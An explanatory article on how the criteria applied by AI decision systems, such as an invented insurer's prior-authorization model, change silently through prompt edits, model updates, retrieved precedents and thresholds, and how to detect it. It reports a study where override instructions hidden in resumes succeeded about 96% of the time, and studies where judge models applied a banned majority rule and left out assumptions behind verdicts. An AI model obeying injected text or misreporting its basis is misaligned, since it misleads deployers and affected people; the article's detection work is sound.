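# Silent changes in the criteria that AI decision systems apply: how to detect them and what the law requires

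## Written criteria, applied criteria and silent change

Insurers, banks and public agencies use AI systems to approve or deny requests, or to advise the staff who do. The organization that runs such a system, called the deployer, usually publishes the rules it promises to follow. The system can start deciding the same cases differently while those rules stay the same. This can happen when an engineer edits the model's instructions, a vendor replaces the model, someone updates the documents it uses, or a manager changes a cutoff. A claim that would have been approved in March may then be denied in April under the same published rules.

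The written criteria are the rules a deployer has published, filed or promised to apply. The applied criteria, also called operative criteria, are the rule that best describes how the whole system, including the people in it, turns the facts of a case into a decision. Silent drift is a change in the applied criteria, intended or not, that nobody announces to those affected.

Written and applied criteria diverged long before AI. In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed constancy through time and a match between official action and declared rule among the conditions that make law possible. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) recounts that Scott Snook, who analyzed the accidental shooting down of two US Army helicopters, coined the term "practical drift" for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Among clerks or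 soldiers, this uncoupling takes months and spreads unevenly, whereas an edit to an AI system can change every decision from the next minute on.

### One request for nursing-facility care

The best-documented case comes from US health insurance. Prior authorization is the approval that a patient or provider must get from an insurer before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. The *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, describes the usual steps: a provider submits the request, the insurer reviews it against its clinical guidelines and decides, and the patient or provider may appeal a denial.

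In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private health plans to provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. These plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 7.7% of the requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. For basic benefits, the plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria rather than set their own. The Social Security Administration's *Covered Level of Care* (2022) lists the conditions for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The patient must need skilled care daily, the care must be for a condition that was connected with the hospital stay or arose in the facility, and it must be care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide.

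Suppose an invented Medicare Advantage insurer, Larkfield, publishes five criteria for such stays:

1. The patient is medically stable.
2. The patient needs skilled nursing or skilled therapy, and an eligible practitioner has ordered it.
3. The patient needs that care daily.
4. As a practical matter, no less intensive setting can provide it.
5. Recent records document the patient's condition and ability to function.

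Larkfield's wording closely follows a real policy, Independence Blue Cross' *Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF)*, and leaves room for judgment in the same places. Neither policy says how many hours of steady vital signs make a patient "medically stable", or whether a daughter who lives nearby makes care at home practical. Independence Blue Cross defines "recent" as the past 24 hours. Larkfield doesn't define it, so its meaning has to come from something other than the published text.

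Ruth Dunne, 81, is in the hospital after surgery for a broken hip. On Thursday a discharge planner sends Larkfield her file. Software extracts the facts: her vital signs are steady, her surgeon has ordered daily physical therapy, she can walk twenty feet with one person's help, she lives alone up a flight of stairs, her daughter lives ten minutes away, and the latest therapy note is 40 hours old. The next step is retrieval, which means looking up documents or past cases and adding them to a model's input before it decides. This step adds the five criteria, an internal memo on support at home and two earlier hip-fracture cases. The software combines all this with Larkfield's standing instructions into one text, called the prompt.

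A language model uses the prompt to produce a short assessment of each criterion and a score between 0 and 1 for the whole request. Mrs. Dunne's request scores 0.74, lowered by uncertainty about whether her daughter could manage. This is below Larkfield's routing threshold of 0.80, so the request goes to human review instead of being approved automatically. A reviewer opens the file with the model's assessment beside it, decides that therapy at home would not be practical, and approves the stay. Larkfield then sends the hospital a letter.

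Much of this chain could have been different on another day, even if nothing about Mrs. Dunne had changed. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompt, retrieved material, thresholds and review procedure in force when Larkfield decides a case.

### The system as a function

Let $x$ stand for the facts of a case and $c$ for the configuration. The whole chain, from file to letter, then amounts to a function that gives the probability of approval:

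$$f_c(x) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid x, c)$$

It has to be a probability, because language models can produce different output from the same input and two reviewers can disagree about the same file. If requests with Mrs. Dunne's facts score 0.80 or more in 30% of runs, and reviewers approve 60% of the rest, her chance of approval is $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$.

After a complaint about a stay approved on old paperwork, an engineer at Larkfield adds an instruction to the prompt to treat outdated records as missing, without defining "outdated". In practice, the model accepted therapy notes up to three days old under the old configuration, but under the new one it rejects any note older than a day. Requests like Mrs. Dunne's no longer reach the threshold, and reviewers now see "no recent records" at the top of the screen and approve only 20% of them. Although the facts of her case are the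 same, her chance of approval has fallen from 72% to 20%.

In this notation, drift is a difference between $f_c(x)$ and $f_{c'}(x)$ for the same $x$, where $c'$ is the later configuration. Both readings of "recent" fit Larkfield's published text. The insurer can therefore switch from one to the other without breaching its written criteria, and a lawyer who compared the March and April texts would find no difference.

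A case whose decision differs between two runs or two configurations is a flip. A formula in *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift between consecutive versions of a system by the share of requests that flip:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives to request $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of requests. A value above zero identifies requests to inspect but doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because a flip may be an improvement. The measure misses any change that doesn't alter the type of outcome, such as when a denial that used to rest on the patient's stability now rests on her paperwork.

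### Case mix, accuracy, randomness and criteria

In ordinary technical usage, "drift" often means something else. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines model drift as a loss of performance that occurs because real-world data have diverged from the training data. The narrower term "judge drift", used for language models that grade other models' output, is also inconsistent. In *PromptOps* (2026), it can result entirely from a change in the incoming cases, even if the judge stays the same. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses the term for a change in the judge itself, and detects it by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. Because the items stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

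Case mix, the make-up of the requests arriving in a period, can change denial rates on its own. For example, Larkfield might approve 95% of hip-fracture requests and 60% of requests for general weakness. If four in five requests in June are for hip fractures and the rest are for general weakness, the overall approval rate is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$. If the split is even in January, the rate drops to 0.775. Denials rise from 12% to 22.5% because the weights on the values of $f_c$ have changed. The function itself is the same, so a patient with given facts is no more likely to be denied than before.

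Accuracy is agreement with an outside standard of the right answer, and it can rise while the criteria change. Suppose a panel of physicians has settled the right decision for 1,000 past requests. In 100 of them, the latest therapy note is between one and three days old, and the panel would approve 60 of those. Suppose for simplicity that the old configuration approves all 100 and the new one denies all 100, so correct decisions in this group fall from 60 to 40. The new configuration also has a model that reads scanned records more reliably, which raises the number of correct decisions on the other 900 requests from 820 to 870. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 91%.

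| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, note one to three days old (100 requests) | 60 | 40 |
| Right decisions, all other requests (900) | 820 | 870 |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 | 88% | 91% |

A vendor could truthfully report an improvement of three points even though every patient with a two-day-old note had gone from approval to denial. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern in real updates, where a newer model scored better overall but did worse on particular cases. Even if the panel had sided with the stricter reading all 100 times, the criteria would still have changed, though for the better.

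Random variation is the variation that remains when the configuration and the facts are both fixed. With an approval probability of 0.72, two independent runs of Mrs. Dunne's request under the old configuration disagree $2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28$, or about 40%, of the time. Some decisions will therefore flip in any comparison, even without drift. Differences in wording cause more flips. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumer complaints about financial companies in different social styles, with instructions to keep every fact, and gave the versions to three AI systems that chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites altered a fact, but the disagreement persisted among those that had passed two independent checks. If $x$ represents the facts of a case rather than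 the wording of the file, the variation caused by wording is also noise around $f_c(x)$.

Academic peer review provides a clean example of changed criteria. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave papers submitted to a machine learning conference to successive versions of commercial models, with the same review form and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers on the accept side. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 10% of the same papers; 95 papers moved down and none moved up. Case mix can't explain the fall, because the papers were identical, and randomness was far too small to explain it. When Guo repeated the reviews of a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, each Opus version changed its verdict on one paper, whereas the change of version had changed the verdict on 15 of 22.

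Guo compared the two versions before the conference had decided on any of the papers, so the comparison did not measure accuracy. One can show that a standard has changed without knowing what it should be. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly. On a further 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version, but the share they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. This does not mean that every insurer's system will shift as much, but a deployer that monitored only the ranking could have missed most of this change.

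### Silent without being deliberate

Larkfield's engineer wanted to stop approvals on stale paperwork without tightening the rule for everyone else. Such repairs often affect more cases than intended. *PromptOps* notes that a prompt revision that corrects known failures can spoil cases the system used to handle well. The system can also change when the deployer has done nothing. Chishti and colleagues describe how providers change a model's weights, safety policies or serving equipment without changing its name. They point to three bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own trials, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. They suspected a silent change in infrastructure but concede that a deployer often cannot tell an update from ordinary randomness. The configuration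 in Larkfield's records may therefore not be the one that is running.

The change is silent to the hospital. Its discharge planner has learned from a year of approvals that Tuesday's therapy note is enough for a Thursday request. Had she known of the new reading, she could have asked the therapist for a fresh note on Thursday morning. Instead, she receives a denial that cites the fifth criterion in its usual wording, without any notice that it is now read differently. NAIC records that providers made similar complaints to state regulators about insurers in general, reporting delays and denials after insurers failed to communicate changes in their processes or codes.

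Appeals correct some of this for those who file them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, that patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, and that 95% of the appeals ended in approval. The appealed cases may well have been the strongest. Still, more than four in five denials stood because nobody appealed them, and a planner who believes she has misread a familiar rule has little reason to appeal.

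US law gives some weight to this kind of reliance. Under the change-in-position doctrine, an agency that changes policy must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider those who relied on the old policy. Larkfield is a private company and is subject to different rules. But Katten's *CMS Clarifies Boundaries on AI in Coverage Determination* reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has warned plans about AI that shifts coverage criteria over time.

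### The question of proof

Suppose the hospital complains, and Larkfield replies that it has seen no change in its criteria. That reply may be sincere and still be weak evidence that the criteria are unchanged. In June, 12% of requests were denied. If approval rates then fall from 95% to 90% for hip fractures and from 60% to 50% for general weakness, in a month when hip fractures make up 95% of requests, overall approval is $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.88$. The dashboard still shows 12% denied, although patients in both groups are now less likely to be approved.

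Spot checks can miss a change just as easily. If a new reading of a criterion affects only 2% of requests, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. An alarm doesn't prove that something changed, either. Li tested a common monitoring method, which repeats a standard significance test every time a new result arrives, on data streams in which nothing had changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

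To support its reply, Larkfield would need evidence that could have contradicted it. A replay test runs the same set of cases through the old and new configurations and compares the decisions, so a change in case mix can't explain any difference. Some decisions will flip anyway, so Larkfield must also set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference that still counts as no material change. A vignette test systematically varies the facts of invented cases to measure how much each fact affects the decision. Larkfield could submit Mrs. Dunne's file with a therapy note 10, 40 and 70 hours old and change nothing else. To show a change over time, either test needs the old model's decisions on the same cases. If the vendor has retired that model and Larkfield kept no record of those decisions, the comparison is impossible.

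## How prompts, model updates and retrieved documents change decisions

Larkfield's criteria do not define "recent" or cover a request that only half meets two of them. The model settles such points each time it assesses a file, so a prompt edit, a new model version or a refreshed document store can change how it settles them and therefore the criteria it applies. Changing a threshold or retraining reviewers affects the decision only after the model has produced its assessment.

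### Gaps in the criteria

Take another hip-fracture patient, and suppose the model rates how fully she meets each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. She gets 1 for each of the first three, 0.6 for whether care at home would be impractical and 0.9 for recent records. If all five criteria count equally, her overall score is 0.90 and Larkfield approves the stay automatically. If the question of home care counts for half and the other four criteria share the rest, her score is

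$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9) \approx 0.79$$

This is just under the routing threshold of 0.80, so a reviewer decides. Both weightings fit Larkfield's published text.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for a definite verdict that rests on an undeclared assumption of this kind. They also test whether a rubric, or scoring guide, settles a comparison between two candidates. Let $x$ be the vector of differences between the candidates on each criterion, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric settles the comparison only if $w^\top x$ is positive for every $w$ in $W$ or negative for every $w$ in $W$. If the sign depends on the weighting, a judge that names a winner is relying on an assumption that is not in the rubric.

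To see how often models do this, the study gave six of them pairs of answers with ready-made scores on five criteria. The prompt told the models to name a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and not to use weights or majority voting. The models made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs that had a clear winner or an exact tie. In the other 1,345 pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion, so the models should have declined to choose. Depending on the model, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of these pairs. The study then swapped the order of the answers to separate stable preferences from a habit of picking whichever came first. In 577 instances a model chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the answer that won on more criteria, so the models were applying the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

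Models that wrote out their reasoning first almost stopped breaking the rule, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. But this only helps when there is a rule to follow, because better reasoning can't recover a weighting that nobody wrote down. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared the answers' text under a rubric that didn't cover trade-offs, it left out the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

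Similar gaps appear in the test sets used to measure how well AI systems apply written policies. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine of them. In one, the system must decide whether a record of an AI agent's actions violates a policy. This test set contains 279 groups of entries in which the policy and the record are identical but the official answers conflict. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least one entry in each group wrong. Xiao and Cai caution that some of these conflicts may come from labeling errors or details lost in the summaries rather than from gaps in the policies.

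Many organizations put their official policy straight into the prompt and leave the model to work out the boundary cases. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested the effect of filling those gaps with explicit rules. Badhe and Tiwari kept the policy text and the model fixed, and added a "playbook" of short rules that another model derived from 240 to 480 labeled examples. On three benchmarks covering hate speech, social bias and unfair contract terms, macro-F1, a combined accuracy measure, rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points. They present the playbook as a way to make enforcement fairer and easier to audit, because each decision cites the rule behind it. The results also show that rules outside the official policy can change many decisions while the policy itself stays the same.

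### Edits to the prompt

Badhe and Tiwari explain why a repair like the one Larkfield's engineer made can affect more cases than intended. Whoever writes a corrective rule looks at the system's errors and finds a condition that matches them. The same condition often matches cases that the system already decides correctly. Over a set of $N$ cases, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta \text{Acc} = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{broken}}{N}$$

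If an instruction fixes 40 decisions in 1,000 and breaks 35 others, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point even though 75 decisions have changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks fixed and broken items separately across prompt revisions for this reason.

A prompt edit can change decisions without adding a rule. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of answers under two prompts that differed in style but had the same meaning. The researchers ran each of ten questions 20 times per model and prompt, and recorded which answer won most often. Changing the prompt reversed the winner in 5 of 20 combinations of question and model. The repeated runs rule out a chance flip in a single trial as the explanation, though a close majority can still reverse by luck.

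A model that gives stable results when a prompt is repeated may still decide differently when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the 20 most promising genes from a fixed table. The lists from two similar prompts ranged from nearly the same to almost entirely different, depending on the model, even where each prompt gave stable results when repeated. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in instructions. But an engineer who rewords a prompt can also shift its emphasis without meaning to.

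Changing the prompting method can reverse the priority of two criteria. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. GPT-4o and a Claude 3.5 model normally put drinking habits ahead of age, but both put age first under a method the researchers call memoryless prompting. These models are old, but few experiments show this effect so directly.

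The answer format and the order of the material can also affect decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models screen 210 resumes using six answer formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the resumes significantly affected which one they picked. Requests to override the decision, hidden in the resume text, succeeded about 96% of the time. Marking off the resume text from the system's instructions and rules cut that rate to below 6%.

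Other studies found that changes to prompts had small effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Candidates listed first in a group of four gained only 0.11 of a rank position on average. Rewording the hiring instructions seemed at first to change the rating gap between Black and white applicants by 0.32 points, but this was a case-mix error, because the wordings had been tested on different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. This corrected result covers only the gap between groups, so individual ratings could still have moved in both directions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tracked individual decisions and found that two models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of posts as researchers added detail to a content policy.

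Borderline cases probably explain much of the disagreement between these findings. The moderation study used random posts, most of which were presumably easy to classify, whereas *The Coin Flip Judge?* found the most inconsistency on close questions. A deployer with few close cases may see little change after rewording a prompt. But even a small share of changed decisions can matter when denials are rare. At Medicare Advantage's denial rate of 7.7%, changing 4% of all decisions from approval to denial would raise denials by about half.

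Little is public about how often deployers edit the prompts behind coverage or credit decisions. The nearest evidence comes from general-purpose assistants. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything. Most were leaked, but Anthropic publishes some of its own with dates. Across 12 published releases of the prompt for its Claude Sonnet models, the words added and removed in each new version totaled 1,319 on average, with a net growth of 362. That means roughly 840 words were added and 480 removed, so tracking only the prompt's length would miss most of the editing.

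The leaked Claude prompts appeared to change more than ten times as much, by 15,049 words per version. Patsakis and his coauthors warn that this figure may not show how the prompts changed in production, because leaked texts may be partial or reconstructed. They did not test whether the edits changed behavior. They found many prompts with instructions that could conflict. For example, 286 of the 407 contained both language asking for brevity and language asking for thoroughness. When two such instructions do conflict, the model must also resolve the conflict.

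### New model versions under the same prompt

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Most of their tasks had correct answers that anyone could check. More recent studies cover judgments that depend on criteria, and they follow individual cases from one version to the next.

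Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with the same two prompts. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, with human grades as the right answers. With the simpler prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, while moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% from right to wrong. (The paper describes these as shares of the older version's correct grades, but the accuracy figures fit only if they are shares of all grades.) Accuracy in the GPT case fell by about 21 points, so about 7% of grades must have gone from wrong to right, and at least 35% changed in total.

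The same GPT update had a different effect under the other prompt, which broke the task into questions about each passage. There it turned 11.5% of grades from correct to incorrect, but overall accuracy rose. So whether an update improves accuracy can depend on the prompt. For smaller updates, the structured prompt was usually less stable than the other one, so splitting a decision into explicit criteria doesn't reliably protect against such changes either.

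Yu and her coauthors also studied why models in the Gemini family graded passages incorrectly. They had a model classify the errors and checked a sample of 50 by hand. Under the simpler prompt, the largest group of errors, 31%, came from giving too much weight to one aspect of a passage, and another 14% came from reading the criteria too strictly. Under the structured prompt, a third came from a stricter cutoff for marginal passages. In 18% of cases, the new version reasoned soundly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. If an insurer's system made this error, the patient would receive a decision that didn't follow from the assessment in her file.

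Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate the ways in which a new version can score differently. They write the score that version $v$ gives to case $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the assessments on each criterion, $w_v$ the weights, $b_v$ a general leniency and $g_v$ the conversion to a reported score. If only $b_v$ changes, all scores rise or fall together and the order of cases stays the same. If the relative weights change, some cases trade places. If $g_v$ flattens, different cases get the same score. Suppose Larkfield keeps its threshold at 0.80 through an update. Lower leniency would send more patients to human review, and new weights would change which patients are sent. If a flatter $g_v$ gave nearly every request a score of 0.85, Larkfield would approve all of those requests automatically.

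Zhang and Yang observed all three patterns. They used old and new versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, to score research proposals with the same prompt. They then compared the proposals that each version ranked in the top 30%. Repeated runs of the same version also disagree, so they subtracted that rate of disagreement.

| Update | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Excess over repeat runs |
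|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The Gemma row is the most worrying for anyone who monitors average scores, because the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher, and these shifts largely canceled out. The updated Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and specific rationale for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, but the same rewording had made no difference to the older version. A prompt that a deployer tested with one version may therefore fail with the next. Zhang and Yang also gave both versions identical packets of facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed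 the gap between them, so the gap is unlikely to have come simply from differences in background knowledge.

Newer model versions aren't consistently stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) had models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000 with a fixed rubric. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than 4.5. Three other updates changed the average by 19 to 125 points. The models ran on a commercial platform, so changes in its software may have contributed. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would. This gives a deployer with human-graded cases a second way to notice the change.

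A deployer that could predict which few cases an update will make worse could send only those to a person. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested easily computed indicators for this purpose, such as the model's confidence and how far its output had moved between versions, and found none that worked in every setting.

### Retrieved past cases

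Larkfield's system also shows the model two earlier hip-fracture cases. The facts of such cases or their recorded outcomes could influence the new decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two influences.

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies into five or six numbered criteria each. The policies included Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty, Southwest's rules and the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties. From 310 invented requests, they kept 65 close calls that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Three people later compared 40 of these with the written policy and concluded that it did not directly settle 35. For each request, the researchers wrote near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for either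 approval or denial. They showed the model three near-copies at a time, with the recorded outcome set to approval, set to denial or left out.

One refund request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't function but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in 3 of 6 runs. Later runs included three weaker past cases, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The model approved the guest's refund in 0 of 6 runs when those cases were recorded as denied, and in 6 of 6 when they were recorded as approved.

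Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows. Without any past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies. The increase was larger, at 53.7 points, in another set of 34 requests to six fictional organizations, whose rules could not have been in the model's training data.

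The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were shown, past cases that deserved approval made the model about 24 points less likely to approve the new request. Having only ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience compared with having none. The authors offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. The model may infer from the strong cases what the new request lacks, or the strong cases may raise the standard for approval.

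Six other models decided the same requests. Effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Recorded outcomes changed to approval | Facts changed to favor approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 |

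The largest models did not follow the recorded outcomes, but the facts of the past cases affected every model's decisions. If a deployer switched from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus, its store of past cases would still influence decisions, but in a different way. With a second set of near-copies of the request, which differed only on the criterion that made it a close call, GPT-6.1 Sol's decisions moved 7.9 points away from the recorded outcomes.

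Yao and colleagues tested whether changes to DeepSeek's prompt would reduce the effect of past outcomes on its decisions. An instruction not to rely on those outcomes and to decide only from the criteria and the facts reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 29.1. A different sentence, which warned that past decisions might contain errors, reduced it to 21.8. Neither removed the effect, which is one argument for designs that take the final decision out of the prompt.

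In the last part of the experiment, which was closer to a working system, a keyword search chose three examples for each request from a store of all 780 near-copies. Flipping every outcome in the store, so that past approvals became denials and denials became approvals, moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points toward the false outcomes. Removing the near-copies of the request itself, so that the search could find only looser matches, still left a shift of 15.6 points. The experiment detected no such shift in Claude Opus or GPT-6.1 Sol.

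These figures are for close calls, chosen because DeepSeek wavered on them, so the effect across all of an insurer's requests would be smaller. The stored cases were invented, and real records would rarely include three near-copies of a new request. Showing retrieved cases with the right outcomes also reduced agreement with the human answers, by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol, compared with showing no past cases.

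### When decisions become precedents

Suppose Larkfield adds each finished case to the store from which it retrieves examples. The system's decisions then influence its later decisions. Yao and colleagues did not run their experiment over time, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. Let $p_t$ be the share of approvals among similar cases decided in round $t$, and suppose these cases supply all the precedents for the next round. If approvals rise in proportion to the share of approvals among the precedents, then

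$$p_{t+1} = a + L\,p_t$$

where $a$ is the approval rate when every precedent is a denial, and $L$ is the effect of changing them all to approvals. With $L$ between 0 and 1, the rate settles at $a/(1-L)$.

With $L = 0.39$, as for DeepSeek, and $a = 0.44$, approvals settle at 72%. Suppose an engineer then edits the prompt in a way that lowers $a$ by 10 points. In the next round, approvals fall by the same 10 points, to 62%. But the store now contains more denials, so the rate keeps falling, to 58% and eventually to 56%, a total drop of 16 points. With $L = 0.71$, DeepSeek's figure when the search could find near-copies, the same edit would eventually lower approvals by 34 points.

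Reversing the edit doesn't immediately undo its effects. If the engineer restores the old prompt once approvals have settled at 56%, they rise to only 66% in the next round, because the store still holds the denials made since the edit. Larkfield would still decide differently than it did before the edit, even with the same prompt and model. To restore the old criteria at once, it would also have to restore the old store.

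The calculation leaves out several things that would weaken the loop. Older cases usually stay in the store, which slows any change. Human reviewers and successful appeals correct some outcomes before they enter the store. Approved cases also tend to have stronger facts, and in the experiment stronger facts made the next approval less likely. This loop may not exist for a model like Claude Opus, which did not follow the recorded outcomes.

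### Refreshed documents and changed search

The other item in Larkfield's prompt is an internal memo on support at home. Suppose a clinical manager uploads a new edition, which advises that relatives who live within fifteen minutes can usually help. Mrs. Dunne's daughter lives ten minutes away, so the model now rates care at home as more practical, and Mrs. Dunne's score falls. The fourth criterion still reads "as a practical matter", and the engineers who maintain the prompt may not know the memo has changed.

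If the old edition stays in the store, the search may return both editions, and a model that notices the conflict may still handle it badly. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a growing set of documents, some of them misleading, on subjects such as health and finance, and then asking for a recommendation. Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often, in 51% of runs, but also gave the most dangerous recommendations. Mistral-7B acknowledged them least often and gave the safest recommendations. The models were small and old by current standards, and the automated graders exaggerated the danger by a factor of two or more, so the paper presents the result as qualitative. It is still a reason not to treat a sentence in the file about conflicting guidance as evidence that the model handled the conflict well.

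Refreshing a document store can also remove text the model needs. Document stores usually split long texts into passages, and a search returns only a few of them. If a new edition puts a rule and its exception in different passages, the model may receive only one of them and fill the gap itself. Xiao and Cai found a similar fault in a legal test set, where an excerpt from a tax statute left out the rates needed to reach the official answer.

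The documents can stay the same while the search changes. Many systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search ranks stored cases by how close their numbers are to those of the new request. A new embedding model produces different numbers and can therefore produce a different ranking. Imagine three past cases with these similarities to Mrs. Dunne's request:

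| Past case | Outcome | Old similarity | New similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| B | Approved | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| C | Denied | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Larkfield retrieves the top two results. The language model receives two approvals under the old embedding model, but a denial and an approval under the new one.

How much this matters depends on how closely the retrieved cases resemble the request. When Yao and colleagues replaced near-copies of a request with near-copies of another request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes on DeepSeek fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that a better search could give past outcomes more influence by finding closer matches, but the evidence is indirect because they used keyword search and did not test a change of embedding model. Retrieving five cases instead of two, or sorting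 them by date instead of similarity, would also change what the model sees. Larkfield's prompt history would not show any of these changes, because the template stays the same and only the text inserted into it changes.

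## How thresholds and reviewers changed coverage decisions at health insurers

An insurer can change how it decides cases without changing its model, prompts or documents, because the model's output is only one step in the decision. Larkfield could raise its routing threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, or train its reviewers to be more skeptical of the requests that reach them. Internal records and former employees' accounts describe changes of this kind at four large US insurers and their contractors. Most of the systems involved predate today's language models. The companies dispute much of what critics infer from the records, and the cause of several of the changes is still unclear.

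### EviCore's dial

Insurers often hire contractors to handle prior authorization for scans, heart procedures and cancer treatment. The largest, EviCore, belongs to the insurer Cigna and works for plans that cover about 100 million people. In 2024 the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how EviCore sorts requests. An algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, using information from the doctor's office. It can approve a request but can't deny one. If it finds a problem, EviCore's nurses and doctors compare the request with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

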